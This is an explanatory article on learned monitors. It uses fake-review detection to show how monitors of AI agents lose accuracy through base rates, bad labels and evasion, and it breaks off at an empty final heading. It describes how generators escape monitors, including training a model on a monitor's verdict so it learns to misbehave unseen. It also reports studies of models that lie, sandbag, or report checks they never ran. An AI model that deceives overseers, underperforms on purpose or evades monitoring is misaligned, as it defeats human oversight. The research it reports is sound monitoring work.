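# Text generators against learned content monitors: what fake-review detection shows about monitoring AI misbehavior

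## What a learned monitor does and why its accuracy changes

A learned monitor is a classifier trained on examples to score content or conduct and flag whatever looks bad. Review sites use monitors to find fake reviews, and AI developers use them to check AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop and can call software tools. The generator, which can be a paid writer, a script or an AI model, produces the text or actions being monitored. The operator is the person or organization that runs the generator and can change how it works.

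A monitor that does well in its builder's tests often does worse later, partly because the world changes and partly because operators and models respond to the monitor. Anyone building a monitor or deciding whether to rely on one needs to know how accurate it will remain after they respond, and what determines this. Fake-review detection offers useful evidence because researchers have worked on it for almost twenty years against sellers with money at stake.

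### From labeled examples to a flag

To train a monitor, someone gathers a set of items, labels each one as bad or harmless, and converts it into a list of numbers called features. The simplest conversion for text is the "bag of words", which *Survey of review spam detection using machine learning techniques* (Crawford, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues, 2015) explains with hotel reviews. Each word in the vocabulary has a column, and a review gets a 1 in that column if it contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. "The hotel rooms were so great" gets a 1 for "hotel" and for "great" and a 0 for "bad". Other features come from outside the text, such as the gap between a reviewer's star rating and the product's average.

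The next step is to boil the features down to one score. In the first full study of fake reviews, Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, described each Amazon review with 36 features of the review, the reviewer and the product, and combined them by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆x₃₆

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until labeled spam tends to score near 1 and everything else near 0. The score estimates the probability that a review is spam. Jindal and Liu liked this because a site can count a doubtful review for less without deciding whether it is spam.

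Newer monitors for AI agents often ask a language model for a score instead of using hand-built features. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had language models rate an agent's conduct from 1 to 10 and, for most of the models, averaged five ratings.

Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more harmless ones, so in practice the choice depends on how many false alarms the human reviewers can get through. Sometimes no usable threshold exists. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested gave its top score to at least 63% of harmless runs, so no threshold could flag anything without flagging those runs too.

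### Four measures of accuracy

Recall is the share of bad items that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. Some work on AI monitors, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), uses "miss rate" for one minus recall and "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate.

All three depend on the threshold, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the chance that a random bad item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Jindal and Liu got an AUC of 0.78 on copied reviews, which they treated as almost certainly fake, and only 0.63 when they used the text alone. They got 0.987 on advertisements, other non-reviews and rants about a brand. This higher figure is sometimes mistaken for the result on fake reviews, as in *Fraud Review Detection*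 (Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues, 2021), which gives it as the study's result for fraudulent reviews in general.

A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many harmful tasks. The simplest monitor in the Pramod benchmark had an AUC of 0.90 on harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking steps. With a false positive rate of up to 10%, it caught 78% of them. That limit is generous, because few companies could review a tenth of their harmless traffic by hand.

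### Why the same monitor can look excellent or hopeless

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one kind of item, so neither depends on how common bad items are. Precision does. If π is the share of items that are bad (the base rate), then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks a million reviews, of which 10% are fake. It catches 90,000 of the 100,000 fakes and wrongly flags 9,000 of the 900,000 honest reviews, so about 91% of its flags are right. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false positive rate, checks a million agent actions of which 1 in 10,000 is bad, it catches 90 of the 100 bad actions and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its flags are right.

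The 10% figure is roughly realistic for reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a British government finding that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake, while Crawford and colleagues mention a Canadian government estimate of a third. For AI agents, the rate depends heavily on what counts as bad behavior and on whether it is measured per session or per action. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) found that in 1.8% of real coding sessions from a public dataset, the agent severely oversold its work, for instance by reporting checks it had never run. A session contains many actions, so the rate per action would be far lower.

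| Where the monitor runs | Bad items per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it bad | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| Reviews, 10% fake | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| Coding sessions, 1.8% bad | 18,000 | 16,200 | 9,820 | 62.3% |
| Agent actions, 1 in 10,000 bad | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Many benchmarks resemble the top row because their builders want plenty of bad examples to study. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of precision.

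A monitor with low precision can still be useful as a first filter. In the bottom row, one in 112 flagged actions is bad, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions, and a slower, more careful check can then review the flagged ones. But if flags trigger penalties directly, nearly everyone penalized is innocent. For half the flags to be right at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

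The same arithmetic applies to measured base rates, because measuring them usually requires a monitor. If a judge has a 1% false positive rate, false positives alone would account for more than half of a measured rate of 1.8%. To address this weakness, Transluce had a second model argue against every severe case.

### Opinion spam: who buys it and why

Opinion spam consists of fake reviews meant to mislead readers about a product or business. Most people who buy them are sellers who want better ratings, but some want to lower a competitor's. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a market that operates openly, largely through Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialized websites also supply fake reviews, using networks of people or bots. According to the University of Illinois at Chicago's *Opinion Spam Detection* project page, hired posters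 in China are called the "water army", and customers there can also bribe a site's staff to delete posts they dislike.

Businesses have a clear financial motive to fake reviews. Shehnepoor and colleagues cite an estimate that one extra star on Yelp, the American review site, may raise a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. A few reviews can be enough to change a rating. Half the products in the Amazon data that Jindal and Liu collected had exactly one review.

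In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied which restaurants fake reviews, using the roughly 16% of restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden as a proxy for fraud. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to cheat, and chains, which depend less on Yelp, were less likely. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious negative reviews. The proxy is imperfect because Yelp's filter is itself a monitor, and nobody outside the company knows its recall. Still, the pattern is better explained by business incentives than by a few dishonest owners, and it implies that the amount of fraud will change with the payoff. Osborne adds that honest sellers who fall behind cheating rivals feel pressure to buy reviews themselves.

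A good fake review is hard for a monitor to catch because it has no visible defect. Unlike email spam, which contains an advertisement, it contains the same kind of sentences as a real review. Jindal and Liu read a large number of reviews and could not reliably pick out the fakes by hand. Detection therefore uses three families of methods, which examine the wording of reviews, the behavior of accounts (their timing, volume and pattern of ratings), and groups of accounts that work together, whether one person or many control them.

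Early research worked around the labeling problem. Jindal and Liu trained a classifier on near-identical copies among 5.8 million Amazon reviews, on the theory that someone who posts the same text about different products is probably lying. By 2010 researchers were using rating behavior to find individual spammers. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) presented a classifier that used wording and was nearly 90% accurate on a set of deliberately deceptive reviews, though later work found that fakes made for research use different words from fakes on real sites. Researchers went on to study groups of spammers, then to use neural networks and methods that analyze links between accounts and products. A survey by Shehnepoor and colleagues listed bots alongside single writers and groups as a source of fakes. Language models then made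 fluent text very easy to produce. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, people told real reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, and general-purpose language models did no better. Purpose-built detectors have done better in some studies, but others found that they may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

### Drift and adaptation

Some of the change over those years is drift, meaning it would have happened even if no site had ever run a monitor. Customers review new kinds of products, slang changes, and honest reviewers start using a chatbot to tidy their prose. Incentives drift too. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports research from Trustpilot, a review site with an interest in the matter, indicating that reviews are gaining commercial importance because shoppers now ask AI tools what to buy. If that brings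 in more fakes, the base rate rises, and precision changes even if every fake is as easy to spot as before.

Adaptation is change that the monitor causes. After drift, a monitor's owner can label fresh data, retrain, and expect the gain to last until conditions change again. Under adaptation, the retrained monitor becomes the new target for evasion, so the gain may start shrinking as soon as the owner puts it to use. Drift and adaptation can look identical in the logs. One way to tell them apart is to score some traffic without acting on the scores. If accuracy declines only where flags have consequences, that suggests adaptation.

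Most published accuracy figures were measured before anyone had adapted to the monitor being tested. Jindal and Liu attribute their AUC of 0.987 partly to spammers having made little effort to hide. Pramod and colleagues, whose best monitors scored 0.95 or higher, warn that results on their fixed benchmark don't show how well the monitors would work against an opponent who is trying to get through.

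Adaptation can happen in three ways. In the familiar one, an operator works out or guesses what the monitor reacts to and deliberately changes tactics. Osborne reports that review brokers have kept pace with better detection this way. It takes thought and usually money, and it stalls when the operator can't tell what went wrong.

Selection requires no insight into how the monitor works. Operators try many variants, the monitor removes some, and people keep and copy whatever stays up. Large platforms provide a lot of this feedback. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reports that Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically. Posters also learn from each removal which review failed.

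Selection alone can halve a monitor's recall, as an invented example shows. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of crude fakes and 30% of subtle ones, and nine-tenths of fakes are crude. Overall recall is 84%. Brokers who sell crude fakes then lose customers to brokers who sell subtle ones, until four-fifths of fakes are subtle. Recall is now 42%, although no broker has learned anything and the monitor catches each kind as often as before. If 10% of reviews are fake throughout and the false positive rate stays at 1%, precision falls only from about 90% to 82%. An owner who checks only the flagged reviews would see that most flags are still correct and that there are fewer fakes to remove, as would also happen if the monitor were succeeding.

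The third route exists only for generators that learn. A developer can include the monitor's verdict in the reward that trains an AI model, which makes unflagged outputs more likely. The developer hopes the model will stop misbehaving, but it may instead learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. This resembles selection, except that the "copying" happens inside the model's weights and can involve far more attempts than a broker could make.

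Hiding the monitor's rules hinders an operator who is trying to reason about them. It helps much less against selection, because the operator can tell that a review passed when it stays online, and it does not help at all when the developer uses the monitor's verdicts in training.

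## Getting labels that match real misconduct

A monitor learns whatever separates the examples labeled bad from those labeled harmless. If the labels are wrong, it learns the wrong difference, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the mistake. Fake reviews are especially hard to label because usually only the people who wrote or bought them know they are fake, so researchers have had to use substitutes for verified labels.

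### Copied reviews and human judges

Jindal and Liu treated copied reviews as spam and other reviews as honest. They broke each review into word pairs and counted two reviews as copies if they shared at least 90% of the pairs found in either. They ignored cases where one account posted the same text twice about one product, since the customer may just have clicked the button again. Among reviews of manufactured goods, they found 4,488 copies and 218,514 other reviews.

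The "honest" pile must contain many fakes that nobody copied, and the evaluation penalizes a model for ranking them as likely fakes, so the AUC of 0.78 may understate how good the model was. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* argues that the copies are unlikely to represent fakes in general and that ordinary plagiarism software could find them anyway. In *Fake opinion detection*, Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020) even found duplicates to be more common among Amazon reviews that were less likely to be fake. They removed 54 surplus copies from 4,112 reviews of books by authors too famous to need fake reviews, but only 6 from 2,707 reviews of books under suspicion. They guess that paid reviewers have to deliver original text.

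To check whether their model detected anything besides copying, Jindal and Liu ranked the reviews that weren't copies by the model's score and looked at where those with unusual ratings fell. The top tenth of the ranking held 44% of the reviews by people who had reviewed several products of one brand and rated them all well below average. Reviews with unusually high ratings ranked lower than they would have by chance. Jindal and Liu inferred that such reviews are seldom spam. But much of the trade in fake reviews consists of buying five-star ones, so it seems at least as likely that training on copies had fitted the model to the wrong kind of fake.

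Asking people to read reviews and label them works badly. Ott and colleagues gave three students 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The students got 62%, 57% and 53% right, and only the best of them reliably beat chance. They tended to believe what they read, so they caught between 19% and 36% of the fakes. Adding judges doesn't fix this. A majority vote of the three was right 58% of the time, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.11. (Judges agree much more when they label whole groups of accounts and can see conduct as well as wording.)

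### Fakes written to order

Ott and colleagues avoided the problem by commissioning fake reviews. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they paid 400 people $1 each to write a review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. The workers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, favorable review written as if by a customer.

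The labels on those 400 fake reviews are indisputable, but the labels on the honest half of the data are less certain. That half consists of 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. Ott and colleagues chose the city's most-reviewed hotels, because they expected popular hotels to attract fewer fakes, and excluded first-time reviewers. They also matched the two halves for length. A classifier using single words and word pairs then labeled 89.6% of the reviews correctly when tested on hotels that were not in its training data.

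The design is careful, but the two halves of the dataset differ in more than honesty. Travelers with a posting history wrote one half, and people doing a quick job wrote the other about a hotel they may never have visited. A classifier can score well by detecting any of those differences, most of which would be missing on a real review site.

### What happened on Yelp

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants. They labeled the reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden as fake and the rest as honest. Using word pairs, the method was 67.8% accurate for restaurants and 64.4% for hotels. To check that their own code wasn't causing the lower accuracy, they reran the method on the crowdsourced reviews and got 88.8%. On four- and five-star Yelp reviews of popular hotels, chosen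 to match the crowdsourced reviews, they got 67.6% at best.

To explain the gap, they compared how often each word appears in fake and honest reviews. Let F(w) be the share of all the words in fake reviews that are the word w, and N(w) the same share for honest reviews. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a sum over all words:

KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) log₂ [F(w) / N(w)]

It is 0 when the two sets use every word equally often, and it grows when fakes lean on words that are rare in honest reviews. KL(N‖F) measures the reverse, and the two usually differ. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both sets with their average, M = ½(F + N):

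JS = ½ KL(F‖M) + ½ KL(N‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence runs from 0 for identical word distributions to 1 for sets with no words in common. It was 0.274 for the crowdsourced data, 0.118 for Yelp hotels and 0.096 for Yelp restaurants. Yelp's hidden and visible reviews were therefore much closer in wording than the two sets of crowdsourced data, which gives a text classifier smaller differences to learn from.

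For the crowdsourced data, the two asymmetric KL values were nearly equal, at 1.007 and 1.104, because the fake and genuine reviews each had many words that the other seldom used. For Yelp hotels, KL(F‖N) was 2.228 and KL(N‖F) was only 0.392, and 200 words accounted for three-quarters of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that people who fake reviews on Yelp mostly write like ordinary customers but overuse a few words, such as "price", "stay" and "deal".

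Mukherjee and colleagues argue that amateurs are easier to catch mainly because of their motives and limited knowledge. A crowd worker knows little about the hotel and gets the dollar whether or not the review would fool anybody. Someone faking reviews on Yelp probably knows the business and gains only if readers believe the review. This explanation is plausible, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test it, for example by paying some writers more.

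The word-level figures need some caution. They imply that "we" appears about once in every 8,600 words of the crowdsourced fakes, or roughly five times in all 400 reviews, but one fake that Ott and colleagues print as an example uses it five times. If the counts behind that figure are wrong, the 0.274 may be wrong too, but the drop from 88.8% to 67.6% doesn't depend on it.

### Labels that come from another monitor

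Yelp keeps its filter's method secret, so Mukherjee and colleagues tried to work out what the filter reacts to by training a classifier on five behavioral signals, including the most reviews an account had posted in one day and how far its ratings differed from other people's. Behavior alone gave about 83% accuracy for both hotels and restaurants. Adding word pairs raised accuracy for restaurants to 86.1%, and the paper's introduction and conclusions credit this 86% to behavior.

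They inferred from this that Yelp's filter probably uses behavior too. If it does, the 86% partly measures agreement with the filter. If an enthusiastic newcomer posts six honest reviews in a day and the filter hides them all, a classifier that flags those reviews is counted as correct on all six.

Mukherjee and colleagues defended the labels. They left out signals that filtering itself would change, such as the number of "useful" votes, since a hidden review collects few. They also argued that people whose reviews were hidden behaved in ways that genuine customers rarely do. Leaving out those signals was sensible, but the argument about behavior does little to show that the labels are correct, because a filter that hides reviews for odd behavior will select reviewers who behave oddly, whether or not they lied.

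Bad labels might also explain why wording did so poorly. Suppose that a text classifier is really 90% accurate and that a share e of Yelp's labels is wrong at random. Its measured accuracy would be

0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e

which comes to 68% when e is about 0.275. More than a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong, which seems like a lot for a filter that the company had been running for years. Nobody outside Yelp can rule it out, though, and the high score for behavior is no reassurance. A classifier that reproduces the filter's mistakes scores well however many there are.

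All these accuracy figures come from samples with equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews. In the full data Yelp had hidden about 14%. At those natural proportions, wording got an F1 of 31.9 for hotels and 32.2 for restaurants. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Word pairs had reached 71.1 on the balanced restaurant data. A monitor that flagged every review would score 25 at the natural proportions, so 32 is a small improvement over flagging everything.

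A larger share of flags from a behavior-based classifier would also be wrong at the natural proportions of hidden and visible reviews. In the balanced test, the classifier with 86.1% accuracy caught 87% of hidden restaurant reviews and flagged about 16.5% of visible ones. If those rates held at the natural proportions, about 47% of its flags would be right. The flags could still help decide what a person should look at next, but they would be much less reliable than "86% accurate" suggests.

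### Reviews traced to buyers

Most sites have no mature filter to learn from, so it matters whether commissioned fakes can stand in for real ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on the crowdsourced fakes and tested it on Yelp hotel reviews, accuracy was between 52% and 55%. Either crowdsourced fakes are unlike real ones or Yelp's labels are unreliable. Researchers can't determine which from that experiment, but they can with labels that don't come from a filter.

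Fornaciari and colleagues got their labels from a scandal. In 2011 and 2012, newspaper reports and investigations by a crime writer, Jeremy Duns, exposed authors who had bought praise on Amazon. One paid reviewer, who earned $10 to $20 a review from agencies, told the press about her work. Fornaciari and colleagues treated everything she had posted as fake, along with all the five-star reviews of books by four authors who admitted buying reviews, for a total of 776. They treated as genuine another 776 five-star reviews, of classics and of bestsellers by writers such as Stephen King. They then paid crowd workers to write a fake review to match each of these 1,552 reviews.

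With this set they could change the fake reviews used for training while testing on the same bought reviews. The table shows their results for wording next to the earlier ones. Half the reviews in each test set are fake.

| Fakes used in training | Fakes used in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced, hotels (Ott and colleagues) | Crowdsourced, hotels | 89.6% |
| Hidden by Yelp, restaurants (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Hidden by Yelp, restaurants | 67.8% |
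| Crowdsourced, hotels (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Hidden by Yelp, hotels | 52–55% |
| Bought, books (Fornaciari and colleagues) | Bought, books | 89.6% |
| Crowdsourced, about the same books as the bought fakes | Bought, books | 75.8% |
| Crowdsourced, about the same books as the honest reviews | Bought, books | 50.8% |

In the last two rows, crowdsourced fakes worked as training data only when they and the honest reviews were about different books. Accuracy was then 75.8%, but the classifier could get a long way by recognizing the subject. When both were about the same books, it could no longer do so, and accuracy fell to chance. In a separate test, a classifier distinguished bought from crowdsourced fake reviews of the same books with 86% accuracy, so at least for these books, the two are different kinds of text.

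The 89.6% for bought reviews is suspect for the same reason, since the fake and honest reviews were about different books. The labels are also imperfect. Some five-star reviews of a cheating author's books must come from readers who liked them, and confessions cover only people who were exposed. Still, this is the only one of these sets with real-world fakes that were labeled by something other than a classifier or a guess.

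Scandals are too rare to supply enough training data, so Fornaciari and colleagues also tried labeling reviews by rule of thumb. They called a review fake if at least two of three things were true: another review of the book had appeared within two days, the reviewer used a nickname, and Amazon had no record of the purchase. The rule labeled 67% of their 6,759 reviews fake, a share they didn't believe. In the traced reviews, nicknames gave almost no information about whether a review was fake.

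### Staged lies in AI models

Developers of AI monitors have a similar problem and fewer ways to solve it. Confirmed cases of a model strategically deceiving the people who run it are scarce, so researchers create their own. They instruct a model to lie, put it in an invented situation where it has an incentive to lie, or train it to lie. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained-in fault a "model organism". Like the $1 hotel reviews, the lies produced by all three methods are easy to label because the researchers arranged them.

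Even then the label can be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a false statement isn't enough to show strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to mislead them. A model that plays a deceptive character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, making its false answer sincere.

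They suggest varying the circumstances to see whether the behavior adapts, as with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. The difference between habit and plan matters when someone trains a monitor on habitual false reports and relies on it to catch planned ones. It doesn't matter if the monitor only has to catch the habitual kind, because a false report does the same damage whatever produced it.

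Sometimes the staged examples don't come from the model that the monitor will watch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team had to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on transcripts from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it had told to do badly at math. The weaker model does worse than the suspect models even when it tries, which makes its honest examples less clear. Using the suspect models themselves was no better, because the team had no task on which it could be sure they were trying until it was able to train them.

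*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measures how much accuracy a probe loses when it moves from instructed to uninstructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed cases, the prompt contained a fact and an order to be honest or deceptive about it. In the "spontaneous" cases, the prompt gave no such order, only a scenario with a reason to lie, and a language model judged whether Llama had lied. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so chance is 0.5.

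Probes trained on instructed lies scored 1.00 on other instructed lies and 0.89 on spontaneous ones. Probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.93 on other spontaneous lies and 0.98 on instructed ones. Training on instructed lies therefore made detection of spontaneous lies only slightly worse, and probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

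The 0.89 is probably optimistic. Luikham got it from the best of several places to read the activations, and a developer with no spontaneous examples couldn't have known which was best. Both sets also used similar artificial scenarios, and the spontaneous ones gave the model a motive to lie, which makes them more like a sting operation than ordinary use.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found a much steeper fall between prompted lies and trained-in ones. They built 13 model organisms and looked for signs that each one held the belief it was hiding. One type behaves as though its user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate a sentence about the user's day into French, it picks the feminine verb forms. They ran these checks because, across seven families of existing model organisms, they found little evidence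 that the models believed anything other than what they said. When a detector fails on one of those existing models, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

They trained each detector separately for each model organism, using prompted lies, and set its threshold on ordinary harmless answers. The results below are median balanced accuracies.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
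| Probe on the model's answer, from earlier work | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| New probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Some of this loss comes from the threshold. The older probe's AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the cutoff was now in the wrong place. Moving the cutoff would help, but choosing a new one requires the missing labeled examples of these lies. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues reproduced the probe's original work, they found an error in the code that set its threshold, and correcting it cut recall from at least 96% to 73%.

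Training may not explain the whole drop, either. Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The two older detectors did about as badly on these models, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

A fourth detector, a language model that read each model's written reasoning, still scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, so, as they acknowledge, they tested this detector only on lies that were visible in the text it read. As with Yelp, the labels depended on the same evidence the monitor used.

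A mismatch between training and test answers can cause false alarms instead of missed lies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes to catch 90% of lies. When the training and test answers came from the same collection, the probes flagged under 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. After training on a different collection of lies, they flagged more than 30% for Qwen models, though the rate was lower for Llama models. If 1.8% of answers were lies, a rise from 3% to 30% would cut precision from about 35% to about 5%. False alarms also depended on who wrote the training answers. At high recall settings, a probe trained on other models' answers flagged over half of one 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers.

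These results don't give developers a standard amount to subtract from a score on staged examples to predict performance on real misconduct. Luikham's two sets were similar, and the loss was small. Cooney and colleagues changed both the kind of lie and how the model came to tell it, and two of their detectors did no better than chance. A developer usually doesn't know how much real misconduct differs from the staged kind.

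None of the three experiments used lies from everyday use. Transluce's study found misconduct in real coding sessions, but language models did the labeling, so a monitor built on a similar model would be scored partly on whether it agrees with models like itself. Some misconduct leaves better evidence. For example, if an agent reports that its tests passed, the log shows whether it ran them. Labels based on such records miss any deception that leaves no record, just as confessions miss buyers of fake reviews who were never exposed. These labels are probably too few and too narrow to train on, but worth saving for the final test because the monitor had no part in producing them.

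## Judging the text alone, and how better generators weaken that

Wording is the only evidence that every review supplies. A site can score the text as soon as it arrives, even when the poster is new and has no history to examine. But the writer controls all of the text, and a better writer, human or machine, leaves fewer signs that the review is fake.

### What wording can give away

Features based on single words and word pairs detect vocabulary that fakers overuse. Their usefulness depends heavily on who the fakers are, which is why accuracy fell from 89.6% on commissioned fakes to 67.8% on Yelp. Researchers therefore added features that count kinds of words instead of particular ones. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) collected 77 features that had worked in earlier studies.

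| Signal | Features | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between a review's sentences | 1 | Repetition and padding |
| Number and length of words and sentences | 4 | Reviews built unlike ordinary ones |
| Parts of speech, including "I" and "you" | 6 | Invented accounts, which may read more like fiction than description |
| Subjective, objective, positive and negative words | 4 | Praise with little detail behind it |
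| Psychological word categories | 62 | Emotions and concerns that writers reveal without noticing |

The last group comes from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that sorts about 4,500 keywords into psychological and linguistic categories and measures how much of a text falls into each.

Later detectors dropped the hand-made list. A neural network trained on labeled texts learns its own features, which often work better but are hard to inspect. Another approach measures how well a language model predicts each word of a text. Text that the model predicts poorly has high "perplexity", and early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

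People write predictable prose too, especially in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity. Those detectors are obsolete, but other detectors can make the same mistake, because almost any property of machine text also appears in some human writing.

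### A neural network writes for Yelp

Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether software could replace paid reviewers. They trained a recurrent neural network that read and wrote text one character at a time on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews. Training took about three days on one computer. A second step swapped in food words suited to the target restaurant.

To test the filters in use at the time, they trained a classifier on the 77 features to separate Yelp's hidden reviews from its visible ones, then ran it on machine-written reviews. At the generator's most varied setting, the classifier had a recall of 58% and a precision of 18%. If about 12% of the test reviews were fake, as is usual in this data, random flagging would have had a precision of 12%, and the classifier must have flagged roughly 35% of real reviews.

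That wasn't an entirely fair test, because the classifier had been trained mostly on human-written reviews. But even after it was retrained on the generator's own output, its F1 was only 0.55 on a test set that was half machine-written. Flagging every review would have scored 0.67.

Human readers missed most of the machine-written reviews. Yao and colleagues collected 594 usable surveys. Each survey showed a crowd worker 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them machine-written. With the generator at its most convincing setting, the workers caught 16.2% of the machine-written reviews, and 40.6% of the reviews they marked as fake were machine-written.

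"Indistinguishable" is a little too strong for this result, because the workers could see some difference. About one review in eight was machine-written, so their precision was three times what guessing would give, and judging by the figures, they wrongly marked only about 3% of real reviews. But they marked so few reviews that they missed five out of six fakes. In a second survey, workers rated the machine reviews they had taken for real at 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.28 for real ones, so these reviews would probably have influenced customers.

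### The counter-detector and what became of it

Yao and colleagues then built a detector that did work. They trained one language model on machine-written reviews and another on real ones. For each character in a new review, the detector compares the probabilities the two models gave it:

score = average of log [ P_machine(next character | text so far) / P_real(next character | text so far) ]

A positive score means the "machine" model predicted the review better, so the detector flags it. Trained on 120,000 machine-written reviews, the detector reached an F1 of 0.98 on the same output that the 77 features had failed on. Trained on only 1,000, it reached 0.80.

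The detector worked because the generator was small. A network of fixed size can't store every regularity in 304 million characters of reviews, so its output differs slightly from human text even when the sentences read well. A larger network misses fewer of these regularities. When Yao and colleagues doubled a small generator from 128 to 256 units, the detector's F1 fell by about 4% and the generator took 72% longer to train. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered F1 by only a further 2.7%, while training time rose by 435%. They concluded that a generator big enough to escape detection would be too expensive for nearly everyone.

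As a forecast about fraud, this soon proved wrong, because the faker didn't have to pay for the training. By 2019 anyone could download a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) adapted its smallest version to Amazon and Yelp reviews. When 80 volunteers tried to pick the one real review out of four, their choices were close to random. Three automatic detectors did better but were still far from accurate.

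Better generators didn't make detectors useless. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) built a generator from machine-translation software and found that classifiers trained on earlier kinds of fakes, including Yao's, missed its reviews. A classifier trained on the new generator's output then reached an F1 of 0.97. The flaw that Yao and colleagues exploited probably shrank as models grew, but a defender with enough samples from a new generator could often find another flaw. Review sites have difficulty getting those samples because the reviews they receive aren't labeled as real or fake.

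### People and chatbots as judges

By 2025 people had no measurable advantage. Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in the style of real customers. In Britain, 288 adults read all 50 in random order, labeled each one real or fake, and said how confident they were. Seven leading language models did the same task three times each.

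| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.8% | 36% to 50% |
| Machine-written reviews caught | 35.8% | 9% |
| Average confidence | 67% | 86% |

Meng and colleagues describe people and models as having opposite biases. People were more likely to call a review fake the higher its star rating, which helped them with machine-written reviews and hurt them with real ones. The models tended to accept reviews as real, especially long and detailed ones, and one model, Grok-3, called all 50 real. "Opposite" slightly exaggerates the contrast, because people also leaned toward belief and called about 65% of the reviews real. Averaging the two groups' judgments would probably help little, even though they made different mistakes, because neither group was very accurate.

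The result for people comes from many judges but few reviews, and one model wrote all the fake reviews using one set of instructions. The result for language models is already out of date.

### Detectors in 2026

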